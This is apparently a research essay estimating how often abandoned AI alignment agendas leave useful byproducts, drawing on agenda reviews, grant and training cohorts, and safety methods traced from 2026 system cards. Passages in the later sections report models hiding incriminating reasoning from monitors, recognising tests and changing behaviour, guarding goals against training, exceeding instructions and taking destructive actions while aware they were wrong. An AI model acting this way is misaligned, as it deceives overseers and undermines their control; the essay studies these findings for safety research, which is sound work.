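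The original proposal was to read a model's reasoning and punish bad plans found there. The newer researchers turned the reading into a busy field, but they warn against the punishing. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to omit the plan and still carry it out. This danger appears in the title of one paper in the 2025 entry as "the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation." Someone counting at the end of 2024 could easily have recorded the agenda as a failure with no byproducts.

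### Why the later Graveyards are shorter

The 2024 Graveyard has five headings, most of them institutions or teams. One is the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed that year. Another is MIRI's agent foundations group, with a note that some of its members "continue to work on alignment elsewhere". Two members, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, appear in the 2025 review's entries on theory. The heading "Old-school OpenAI" covers two defunct team names and 14 people who had left the company. David Krueger's Cambridge lab is also in the Graveyard, but it had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists it there as active.

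Only the fifth heading resembles an agenda. It covers research by the Alignment of Complex Systems group on how language models behave when they interact. A year later, Arb Research had two large entries on systems of many AIs and named the same group in one of them. None of the five headings adds a clear case of an aim that everyone gave up.

The 2025 Graveyard has three entries. The first is a plan called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation. The second is half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including JEPA, a design in which a network learns by predicting a summary of the missing part of its input. But the same review also refers readers to JEPA in its entry on Scientist AI, which it lists as active. The third is the "science of evals", the study of how far people can trust tests of AI systems, and its entry refers to related work. Eight more groups, including Safe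 Superintelligence, Conjecture and the group behind QACI, are in a separate section because they had no public output.

Agendas were still being abandoned as the lists shrank from 17 entries to five and then three, but the lists' scope and criteria had changed. The first Graveyard included every earlier abandoned agenda its compilers could remember, while the later ones mostly added those from the past year. The standard of proof also rose, from ideas that "seem to be dead" to work "known to be inactive". By 2025 the compilers had also begun to group research by type of solution, with less attention to who was leading it, which *Methodology* describes as making agendas "less charisma-based". A category such as activation engineering continues when one of its founders leaves, unlike an agenda that consists of one person's idea.

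The most important reason is that most agendas that disappear are never listed in a Graveyard, as tracking the agendas active in 2023 shows.

### What became of the agendas alive in 2023

A list of active agendas is better evidence than a list of abandoned ones, because its compilers chose the entries before anyone knew which would last. The 2023 list has 46 agendas, counting two entries on activation steering as one and excluding laboratories with mixed research, headings without a description, and two entries that Gavin said were not really agendas.

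By the end of November 2025, where the third review stops, somebody was still pursuing the aims of 35 of the 46 agendas, or 76%. Only about a dozen had kept the same name or nearly the same one, so a search for the old names alone would have counted about 34 as abandoned within two years. "Safety scaffolds", the layers of filters and monitors around a model, had become "safeguards", with over 100 people working on them. Byrnes's "social-instinct AGI" had become "brainlike-AGI safety". Two separate plans for formally verified AI had merged into guaranteed-safe AI. Concept extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong's attempt to teach systems to extend a concept to new situations as people would, was missing from the 2024 list but returned in 2025 as a paper in a section on training methods.

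In 2026, researchers were still working on scalable oversight, agent foundations and steering vectors. But for most of the 35, the 2025 review is the latest evidence, so some may have ended since.

Gavin suspected that only "a couple" of the 2023 agendas would last until 2028. If aims kept disappearing at the rate of the first two years, about half would still be pursued in 2028. So even if only a couple of agendas keep their names, his forecast could greatly underestimate how many aims survive.

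The other 11 agendas had no live entry and no clear live successor in 2025:

| Agenda live in 2023 | Estimated staff in 2023 | Last review with an entry | Result | Known byproduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap's interpretability tools | 5 | 2024 | Faded | Ungraded |
| Algorithm interpretability (Victor Levoso) | 1 | 2023 | Faded | Ungraded |
| Cyborgism | 6 | 2024 | Faded | Ungraded |
| Sharp left turn project | 2 | 2023 | Faded | Grade 0 or 1 |
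| Boundaries | 1 | 2024 | Faded | Ungraded |
| Performative prediction | 1 | 2023 | Faded | Ungraded |
| Imitation learning | Not given | 2023 | Unclear | Ungraded |
| Shard theory | 4 | 2024 | Unclear | Steering vectors, grade 3 |
| Elicit | Not given | 2024 | Unclear | Research assistant, grade 2 |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | 11 | 2025, no output | Silent | Not counted |
| QACI | 3 | 2025, no output | Silent | Not counted |

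Several of these agendas are the kind that people forget. Levoso had $86,000 to test whether a model trained on records of another system's learning had itself learned how to learn. Rubi Hudson had $33,200 to study forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. An AI rewarded for accuracy might steer events towards its forecasts, and Hudson's remedy was to score several forecasters against each other. The boundaries agenda was an attempt to define mathematically where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, so that an AI could respect that boundary. Cyborgism, a somewhat larger agenda, involved training alignment researchers to think with language models while leaving decisions to humans.

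Imitation learning is unclear because its entry disappeared but the question remained. The 2023 researchers hoped to make AI safe by training it to copy what people do, and a paper in the 2025 list argues that this is "probably existentially safe". Shard theory and Elicit are unclear for the reasons given in their histories.

None of the nine agendas marked faded or unclear appears in a later Graveyard. The 2024 Graveyard lists two of the 46 items, the research on interacting language models and the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but other people still pursue the aims of both. The Graveyards were therefore useless as a record of which of the 46 had died.

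The six agendas marked faded had between one and six people each. Small size did not always end an agenda, since Byrnes's project had one person in 2023 and survived. But when a small agenda does end, there may be no announcement, closure or dissolved team to write about.

### The resulting rates

The strict coding includes only agendas that have faded or probably have. The generous coding adds every agenda whose status is unclear, including those with no known byproduct, and counts steering as a byproduct of shard theory and Elicit as a byproduct of factored cognition. Both use grade 2 as the cut-off and leave out silent agendas. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

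| Agendas | Strict coding | Generous coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Graveyard | 1 of 4: 25% (5% to 70%) | 1 of 6: 17% (3% to 56%) |
| Live in 2023 | 0 of 6: 0% (0% to 39%) | 2 of 9: 22% (6% to 55%) |
| Both together | 1 of 9: 11% (2% to 44%) | 3 of 14: 21% (8% to 48%) |

The bottom row counts the sharp left turn project once, although it is in both groups. The group of agendas that were still active in 2023 is better evidence than the Graveyard, which includes only dead agendas that somebody remembered. The Graveyard's one clear byproduct also came from the most famous of its four faded entries.

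Both combined intervals end just below 50%, which counts against the strong claim that more than half of failed agendas leave something useful. A proper search for outside use could change that result, since at least four of the ungraded agendas had published a paper or a tool. Leap, for instance, released software for tracing why a chatbot gave a particular answer. If a search found real outside use for only two more of the 14 agendas, the generous rate would rise to 36%, with an interval from 16% to 61%.

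The middle claim is still open because the 25% threshold from the hypothetical funding choice lies inside every interval in the table. The central figures are below it in all but one case, which has one byproduct among four agendas. Discounting byproducts that might have appeared anyway would lower these figures further. Steering, the power-seeking theorems and Elicit all had close predecessors, and giving each half credit would cut the generous rate from 21% to 11%.

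Four of the 35 aims counted as live could have been counted as faded: EleutherAI's interpretability tools, the research on interacting language models, a project to define disempowerment formally, and methods for detecting when a model is given unfamiliar data. In each case, different people, or the same people under a much broader heading, now work on something close to the original question. If all four were counted as faded and EleutherAI got credit for its tuned lens (a widely used tool for reading a model's provisional answer at each layer), the combined rates would be 2 of 13 (15%) and 4 of 18 (22%).

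Two years is also a short time for a byproduct to appear. The six faded agendas from the 2023 list could still produce their first widely used results, although agendas don't often do so after everyone has left.

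## Grant and training cohorts followed from the start

Grant records include small projects that nobody would think to put in a Graveyard. The funder lists every recipient before any of them has a result, so anyone can later check what each one produced. Such a group, fixed in advance and then followed, is called a cohort. Following every project makes *a* and *b* equal in the earlier formula, so the apparent rate equals the true rate.

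Cohorts have their own biases. Funders choose projects that look promising, so the spillover rate may be higher among funded projects than among those they turned down. This matters less to another funder, who will also choose among promising proposals, than to someone making a claim about alignment agendas in general. Survivorship bias can also reappear if only the successful recipients keep reporting, as it did in the mutual fund database with the missing returns.

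### The 37 projects of 2015

The best-documented cohort comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that ran the first formal grant competition for AI safety research. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. The teams would share about $7 million over three years, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, added $1,186,000 so that fewer good proposals would go unfunded.

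The selection of 37 proposals from 300 was less orderly than it may appear. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its adviser Dario Amodei argued for 11 first-round proposals that would probably have been eliminated otherwise. Ten advanced and four won grants, so one reviewer's judgement may have determined about a tenth of the cohort. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets drove away some strong applicants and partly explained why so few of the winning proposals involved deep learning. Since deep learning now underlies all the leading AI systems, a similar programme today might well produce more useful byproducts.

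The cohort is also much broader than alignment. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names the leaders of 32 research projects, a $1.5 million policy centre, and four grants for conferences or education. Subjects include autonomous weapons, stock-trading programs and the taxation of a fully automated economy. On a generous reading, about a third of the projects proposed some way to make AI systems do what people intend.

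### A funder's review after a year and a half

Open Philanthropy's 2017 review sorted most of the projects into groups. If the groups don't overlap, they add up as follows:

| Judgement in April 2017 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme | 9 |
| Policy and strategy work, some of which would probably have happened anyway | 6 |
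| People in the effective altruism movement, somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway | 8 |
| Training in reasoning and a summer school, both probably valuable | 2 |
| No comment | 8 |

The reviewers also looked at about eight projects that would not have received grants without Open Philanthropy's money. Going by first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But a project can go as planned without producing anything that others use.

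These judges were friendly to FLI. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions fill much of the review, had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Dewey had low confidence in the judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Because the judges were friendly, the review is more believable when it reports a growing worry that some researchers had put a safety label on work they would have done anyway. Results from those projects would deserve little counterfactual credit, however useful they were.

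Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to spare them unfair damage to their reputations. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, later used public information to check what had become of an early group of another funder's grants. Sempere kept the fuller version private, partly from the same worry that a public verdict might hurt people who had taken a risky bet and produced nothing. The worry is reasonable, but it means that even people who check every project may publish little about the failures.

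### What the 37 projects published

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 publications, along with software, courses, workshops and talks. Matching these to the lead researchers and their collaborators gives the following count:

| Entry in FLI's results | Projects |
|---|---|
| At least one publication | 19 |
| No publication, but the lead researcher spoke, wrote an article or took part in a workshop | 7 |
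| Nothing | 11 |

Excluding the four grants for conferences and education, 19 of 33 projects (58%) published something. Five projects account for 21 of the 43 publications. Open Philanthropy's review lists all 43 as peer-reviewed, but they include working papers, preprints and technical reports. A Swiss laboratory that had promised a "widely applicable" way to control self-improving machines has four of the listed publications, one of which dates from 2013, two years before the grant.

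The list also ends in 2016, when many projects still had a year or two to run, and at least two of the 11 projects without an entry produced work that others still use. One was AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that FLI's $49,310 would help support one part-time researcher until September 2016. That year the group helped survey more than 300 machine learning researchers about when AI would outperform people, and forecasters have used the answers ever since. The other was Heather Roff's project on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Writers on weapons policy still cite the briefing paper that she and Richard Moyes published on the subject in 2016.

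### What other people still use

At the protocol's suggested four hours each, searching for later uses of all 37 projects would take about 150 hours. The smaller sample used here is the eight projects that FLI singled out in its July 2015 announcement, before any had results. FLI counted three projects on learning human preferences but didn't identify the third. The third is assumed to be Paul Christiano's, which Open Philanthropy grouped with Stuart Russell's and Owain Evans's. The grades reflect only well-known later uses, and a project without one is ungraded.

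| Project | Listed publications | Best-known result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning preferences (Russell) | 3 | Assistance games | 2 |
| Learning preferences (Evans) | 2 | An online textbook | Ungraded |
| Human oversight (Christiano) | 0 | RLHF, if the grant deserves credit | Unclear |
| Alignment theory (MIRI) | 6 | Logical induction, quantilizers | 2 |
| Robots that explain themselves (Veloso) | 2 | Spoken accounts of a robot's route | Ungraded |
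| Economics of automation (Webb) | 0 | None known | Ungraded |
| Human control of weapons (Roff) | 0 | The 2016 briefing paper | 1 |
| Policy centre (Bostrom) | 2 | Safe interruptibility | 1 |

Safe interruptibility is a way to train a system so that it doesn't learn to resist or seek interruption by a person. Quantilizers are still in use in a loose sense, since a team at AI Safety Camp in 2025 tested several methods of "soft optimization" based on a reference policy, the family to which quantilizers belong.

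Two of the eight projects reach grade 2 (25%, 95% interval 7% to 59%). FLI presumably mentioned the projects it found most impressive, so the rest may have done worse. Outside the sample, the AI Impacts survey reaches grade 2, and KeYmaera X probably does too, although its makers had an earlier version before the grant. KeYmaera X is a program for proving that software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft behave safely. Counting both, at least 4 of 37 projects reach grade 2 (11%).

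None of these four is spillover from a failed agenda. Russell's proposal named a game between a person and a machine as its core method, and researchers still pursue both assistance games and agent foundations. The survey and the prover were also close to what their makers had promised. Projects that succeed leave the product they set out to make, so the rate among all funded projects is probably higher than among the failures. Therefore, 25% is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the base rate of spillover.

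Christiano's project is the hardest to grade. He proposed to shape a system's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if consulted, and FLI's results don't mention him. Two years later he was first author on the paper that introduced the modern form of RLHF. If the grant gets credit for that paper, the sample's rate rises to 38% and includes a grade 3. But he did that research at OpenAI, with far more resources than a small grant could buy, and RLHF was a planned step in any case. Someone who graded the project 0 at the end of 2016 would have been right, but would have badly underestimated what Christiano went on to do.

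### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a training programme, puts each cohort of newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks or months and write up what they find. In 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research estimated how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

They looked up all 101 people in their sample from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were held online and long enough ago for careers to have changed. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after their camp, not counting their camp project or its sequels. After removing people who already had research experience in related fields, 8 remained, or 7.9% of the sample. They concluded with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of 4% to 15%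 around 8 out of 101.

The assessment also included a survey, which shows how much the estimated rate depends on following everyone. Twenty-four people replied, about a tenth of the 249 who had attended a camp, and 4 of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. That is twice the rate in the tracked group. If the camp had been pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

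The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in the field, and the assessment cites one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Holton investigated independently but invited the directors and the organisers to comment on the draft. Anyone can check the count of 8 against publication records, but these connections could much more easily bias the judgement of whose career the camp changed. The whole estimate depends on that judgement.

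The organisers count about 50 research outputs from past camps, including blog posts. One critic noted that a fundraising page listed only eight papers, and that the two from 2022 or later had appeared at a workshop and in a minor journal. The most recent camp at the time had 52 participants. The organisers answered that they don't aim for prestigious venues, and that the list covers only direct results of camp projects, not what participants published afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of the camp as a school, but it means conceding that most of the camp's value isn't in papers.

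At least one camp project led to something that outsiders used. It resulted in a paper on goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Turner's team found the cheese vector in a maze-solving network from that paper. Nobody has graded the other projects, although AI Safety Camp has made this easier by publishing a summary of each project from 2025, including those that went badly. One team reports "inconclusive results" from some experiments and says it got stuck before finishing others. Another found only small correlations between brain signals and a language model's activity.

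### MATS and other recent cohorts

MATS, a larger and more selective programme, pairs new researchers with established ones. The best figures on its cohorts' output come from *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers 36 people who stayed on after the main programme. It reports that 75% of them (about 27) published a paper, a forum post or some code, and that 57% of those (about 15) had work accepted by a conference. In a separate survey of alumni, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

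These rates are well above those of AI Safety Camp, but the extension takes people who have already passed two rounds of selection, and a conference can accept a paper that nobody uses. A MATS recruitment post reports 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers, roughly a quarter, have at least 37 citations each. Some of those citations will be from other fellows, and the totals don't show how many projects left nothing behind.

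Surveys won't fill the gap, since their respondents may not be representative. *Where do MATS alumni go?* surveyed 123 people in 2025 and warns that the sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. A better source would be the tracker used for *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. Its 584 entries cover five cohorts and include each fellow's paper and citation counts. Someone could group those fellows by project, identify the projects whose aims nobody still pursues, and search for later uses of that work.

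The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants, which form another cohort to follow. Total support for alignment research is £27 million. If half of the 60 projects eventually fade and 6 of those 30 leave something useful, the rate will be 20%, with an interval from about 10% to 37%. Even a perfectly kept record of this cohort might not show whether the rate is above the 25% threshold from the funding example.

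### Trained people as a byproduct

The most valuable thing a failed project leaves may be a trained researcher, because a researcher can move to whatever problem matters next, while a steering vector is useful for a limited set of tasks. Long Ouyang's project in the 2015 cohort, on software that infers what a user means from a few examples, has no entry in FLI's results. Seven years later, Ouyang was the first author of the OpenAI paper that used RLHF to make language models follow instructions, which included the comparison that Ngo cites. The method was completely different, but the two projects had much the same aim of getting computers to do what people want.

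New researchers are also fairly cheap. Holton and Yagudin put the camp's cost at $12,000 to $30,000 for each one it added to the field, compared with about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year. This comparison slightly favors the camp, because somebody must then pay the new researcher's salary. If a university or company pays it, the original funder gets many years of work for only the cost of the camp, but if the same funder has to pay, the new researcher competes with existing ones for money. Holton and Yagudin also assume that more safety research is good and don't measure its quality.

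Credit is harder to assign for people than for tools. Both programmes advertise their link to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." The camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who gave each of them full credit would count Apollo twice. In the camp survey, 8 of the 24 also said the camp had only nudged them in a direction they were taking anyway.

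Almost any funded research trains people, so this byproduct does little to favour one agenda over another, however large it is. Many of the 2015 grants were about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. A student who spends three years on either robot explanations or alignment theory learns to design experiments and write papers.

In the earlier choice between funding an ambitious agenda worth 1 + 4*q* units and a modest project worth 2, the ambitious agenda is worth more when *q* is above 25%. If each also trains people worth 1 unit, the values become 2 + 4*q* and 3, and the threshold is still 25%. Training changes the threshold only if it adds more value in one project than in the other. If training were worth 1.4 units in the ambitious agenda and 1 in the modest project, the threshold would fall to 15%, and if those values were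 swapped, it would rise to 35%.

A hard, strange problem may attract talented people who would never have joined the field to run routine tests. At the 2025 camp, Abram Demski taught his theoretical research programme to four participants, two of whom co-authored his paper. But someone who has spent years on a private theory may find it harder to move to other work than someone who can train and test models. Holton and Yagudin didn't compare projects by subject, so their figures don't show which effect is larger. MATS's records could show this if someone sorted its fellows by the kind of project they joined and checked what they were doing five years later.

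## Safety methods in use in 2026, traced back to their origins

Backward tracing means starting from a tool known to be useful and looking for the research it came from, whereas a cohort study follows projects forward to see what they produced. For alignment, the natural starting point is the tools that the leading AI companies use on their own models. The companies describe many of these tools in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

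Documents from 2026 about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models mention at least 15 methods for making a model behave well or checking whether it does. The count excludes tests of what a model can do, such as help make a weapon, because they measure ability rather than alignment. It is also incomplete because companies don't describe everything they do.

One could trace almost any of these methods back to nineteenth-century statistics, so we need a rule for where to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop at the earliest work that used roughly the same technique for roughly the same purpose. Under this rule, each method originated in a live alignment agenda, a faded one, or ordinary machine learning, which here includes software testing and security.

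### Training

Supervised fine-tuning is an ordinary machine learning method in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists it alongside reinforcement learning as a way to align models with the company's content policies.

Preference training is harder to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection". The obvious source is RLHF, a planned step in an agenda that researchers still pursue. But one could also credit ordinary machine learning, because of the 2011 work on learning from comparisons, or a faded agenda, if the agenda in question was iterated amplification in the narrow sense.

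Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models on written principles. Anthropic aims to give its models the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model a similar document, the company's Model Spec, through many examples of how its principles apply in real situations. The first clear statement of the idea was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and AI feedback then replaced human feedback. This was an attempt at scalable oversight, which is still an active research agenda. The method seems settled, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in how Anthropic's next system card described training.

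The last training method uses an automated attacker and trains the model to resist it. After OpenAI used an attacker called GPT-Red, the model resisted 99.79% of test attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it read, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. According to Google's *Responsibility & Safety*, automated attacks have also made Gemini much better at resisting hidden instructions. The technique goes back to 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier and began training classifiers on the altered pictures. It therefore comes from ordinary machine learning, though safety researchers at DeepMind were the first to have one language model attack another on a large scale, in 2022.

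### Monitoring models in use

All three companies put filters around their models to block dangerous requests or answers. Email providers were filtering spam with trained classifiers in the 1990s, so filters are ordinary too.

Google has added activation probes, small classifiers that need little extra compute because they use numbers the network already calculates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. Detection was most accurate when the probes were combined with a language model prompted to judge the same requests. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had trained classifiers on a network's layers in 2016, as part of research outside alignment, to study what each layer computed.

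Tracing probes back to their origin may understate what interpretability research contributed. The 2025 comparison that counted against sparse autoencoders presumably gave Google a reason to use simple classifiers. If so, interpretability research helped get probes into Gemini even though it didn't invent them.

OpenAI also has automated monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Tamera Lanham made the first clear proposal for this in a 2022 forum post, calling it externalised reasoning oversight. That agenda has since revived, so reasoning monitoring counts as a product of a live agenda. But the method may not stay useful. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and wants auditing methods that don't depend on reading it.

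More generally, the companies look for signs that an AI agent is exceeding its instructions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts this under the heading "AI Control", the name that Redwood Research gave its agenda in 2023. The shared name is decent evidence that the practice came from Redwood's agenda. But computer security staff have looked for suspicious activity on networks since the 1980s, and some of the monitoring of AI agents would surely exist without Redwood.

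### Testing and inspection

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI system puts the model through many invented situations and another grades what it does. On this test, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The idea of having language models write behavioural tests for other language models dates from 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used it to look for flattery and a stated wish to avoid shutdown. It is part of a research agenda that is still active.

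OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The method is ordinary, since software companies have long tested new versions by replaying old traffic.

Another set of OpenAI tests puts a model in a realistic workplace and counts harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and lost data. Without special instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused such outcomes in 3.4% of cases and its predecessor in 18.8%. The link between these tests and impact measures, an agenda that has probably faded, seems weak. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small test worlds, including one that checked whether an agent would take a short cut that left a box permanently stuck in a corner. But testers were checking software for lost data and wrong payments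 decades earlier. A workplace test also doesn't need the penalty for side effects that the agenda proposed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", in which researchers deliberately try to produce a badly behaved model to see whether their tests catch it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this programme in 2023 under the name "model organisms", and it is still active. Software testing has an older parallel. Since the 1970s, testers have planted known bugs and used the share they find to estimate how many real ones remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish.

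The card that Mowshowitz reviewed contains a goal-guarding evaluation, which tests whether a model tries to protect its goals from training. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would do this. Sixteen years later, in 2024, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood first observed something like it in a large language model. The theoretical research behind Omohundro's argument continues, so it too counts as live.

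The remaining two methods look inside the model. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises an analysis with sparse autoencoders from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system flagged training records in which some feature was active above its 99th percentile. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Two months after that system card, Anthropic reported similar evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive.

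The same investigation used activation steering with vectors for emotions and found that steering toward positive emotions led the model to deliberate less and act more destructively. It is unclear whether shard theory has faded, and the main coding counts it as live.

Steering does not seem to have become a routine part of assessments. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the Mythos 5.2 card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model appeared to recognise a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Steering provided such an estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A tool can reach grade 3 through one important use, even if it is not used routinely.

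### The shares

| Method | First clear statement | Main origin | Other defensible origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Routine by the 2010s | Ordinary | None |
| Preference training | RLHF, 2017 | Live | Ordinary or faded |
| Written principles | Constitutional AI, 2022 | Live | None |
| Training against an attacker | Image classifiers, 2013–14 | Ordinary | Live |
| Filters | Spam filters, 1990s | Ordinary | None |
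| Activation probes | Classifiers on layers, 2016 | Ordinary | Live |
| Reasoning monitoring | Externalised reasoning oversight, 2022 | Live | None |
| Monitoring of agents | AI control, 2023 | Live | Ordinary |
| Automated audits | Model-written tests, 2022 | Live | None |
| Deployment simulation | Replayed software traffic | Ordinary | None |
| Tests for unintended damage | Software testing | Ordinary | Faded |
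| Deliberately flawed models | Model organisms, 2023 | Live | Ordinary |
| Goal-guarding tests | Argument 2008, experiment 2024 | Live | None |
| Sparse autoencoders | Use on language models, 2023 | Live | Ordinary |
| Steering vectors | Contrasting prompts, 2023 | Live | Ordinary or faded |

The shares depend heavily on how one settles the mixed cases:

| Coding | Live agenda | Faded agenda | Ordinary |
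|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 9 (60%) | 0 | 6 (40%) |
| Doubtful cases to live agendas | 11 (73%) | 0 | 4 (27%) |
| Doubtful cases to faded agendas | 7 (47%) | 3 (20%) | 5 (33%) |
| Doubtful cases to ordinary work | 4 (27%) | 0 | 11 (73%) |

No method clearly originated in a faded agenda. Even under the coding most favourable to the byproduct claim, only three count as having done so, and two of those, preference training and steering, had close predecessors in ordinary machine learning.

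The balance between live agendas and ordinary machine learning is much less certain. Safety researchers often write the system cards, and they may find their own field's methods more interesting to describe than a filter. Ordinary machine learning is also a far larger field than alignment, so its share doesn't show how much it produces per researcher. Counting all methods equally also hides differences in importance, since preference training affects almost every answer a chatbot gives, while a sparse autoencoder mainly helps auditors.

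The figures can also change while the tools stay the same. If researchers gave up in 2028 on fully understanding neural networks, sparse autoencoders would move to the middle column, and the main share for faded agendas would rise from 0% to 7%.

### Why the share of tools is not the base rate

Backward tracing gives a fraction of today's tools, while the base rate of spillover is a fraction of faded agendas, and either can be high while the other is low. In these invented cases, exactly five tools come from faded agendas each time:

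| Case | Tools in use | Share from faded agendas | Faded agendas | Agendas that left a tool | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 5% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 10 | 50% | 100 | 1 | 1% |

In case A, half of today's tools came from failed agendas, but only one failed agenda in twenty produced a tool. In case B, very few of today's tools came from failed agendas, but half of the failed agendas produced one. Case C is like case A, except that a single failed agenda produced all five of the tools that came from failures.

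In general,

base rate = (share of tools × number of tools) / (number of faded agendas × average number of tools per fruitful agenda).

The system cards give the numerator of this formula but not the denominator, which is the number of faded agendas. The most generous coding traces three tools to three agendas. Two of these, shard theory and impact measures, are among the 14 agendas treated as faded in the generous count of the published lists. Adding the third, iterated amplification, makes 15, so the rate would be 3 in 15, or 20%. This matches the share of tools only by coincidence. If another 45 agendas faded without appearing on any list and left nothing that these companies use, the system cards would be the same, but the rate would be 3 in 60, or 5%.

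Tracing is still a useful check on the number of byproducts, because it can find ones that a search starting from the agendas would miss. The possible link between impact measures and workplace tests is a weak example. Also, if failed agendas had left many tools that companies now depend on, at least a few clear cases should have turned up among 15 methods. Their absence is some evidence against there being many grade 3 byproducts. It has little bearing on grade 2, since a tool can be popular with researchers and never appear in a system card.

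### What citations add

Citations might be a better way to find grade 2 byproducts, because they cover papers that no company uses. Riedel and Deibel made the first large collection of this kind in 2020, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database aimed to include every formal paper since 2016 from 17 organisations with some focus on the safety of such systems, and it listed about 360 of these. It also listed about 570 other items, including older papers and blog posts, and gave citation counts for nearly every item that could have one.

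Citations are very unequally distributed in most of science. In the 1990s, Per Seglen found that the most-cited 15% of articles in three biochemistry journals received half of all the citations. Citations in alignment are probably at least as unequal, but the degree depends on which papers are counted as part of the field. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the border of the field, such as some on interpretability or self-driving cars, have wider audiences and "can dominate the citation counts".

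One such paper can change the results a lot. Suppose 19 alignment papers have 20 citations each, 20% of them from outside the field, and one borderline paper has 2,000 citations, 90% of them from outside. Including the borderline paper raises the average from 20 citations to 119 and the outside share from 20% to 79%. Someone who wanted to show that alignment research spills over into other fields could do it by adding that one paper to the list.

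The database can't establish the real share of outside citations because its totals don't show who cited the work. It also lacks citation dates, which matter a lot for a faded agenda because citations from its active years may come mostly from people working on it at the time.

Riedel and Deibel excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. This rule is sensible for donors who want to know what safety money bought, and it resembles a test of counterfactual credit. But it requires a judgement about motives, which they call "inherently subjective", and it removes the ordinary research needed for a comparison.

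Their quantitative analysis also excludes blog posts. This can make a large difference. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but output rose if blog posts and papers from other organisations are included. Externalised reasoning oversight and model organisms, two of the 15 methods, both began as forum posts, so a similar analysis today could miss their first statement.

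Even a perfect citation count would be a weak sign of use. Riedel and Deibel regard citations as at best a measure of how much people discuss a paper, and compare them to the most discussed topics on Twitter. People can cite a result they have misread, as Turner fears some do with the power-seeking theorems. They can also use a technique without citing its inventors. Where OpenAI describes training Astra to resist hidden instructions, it cites only GPT-Red and does not mention the image researchers of 2013.

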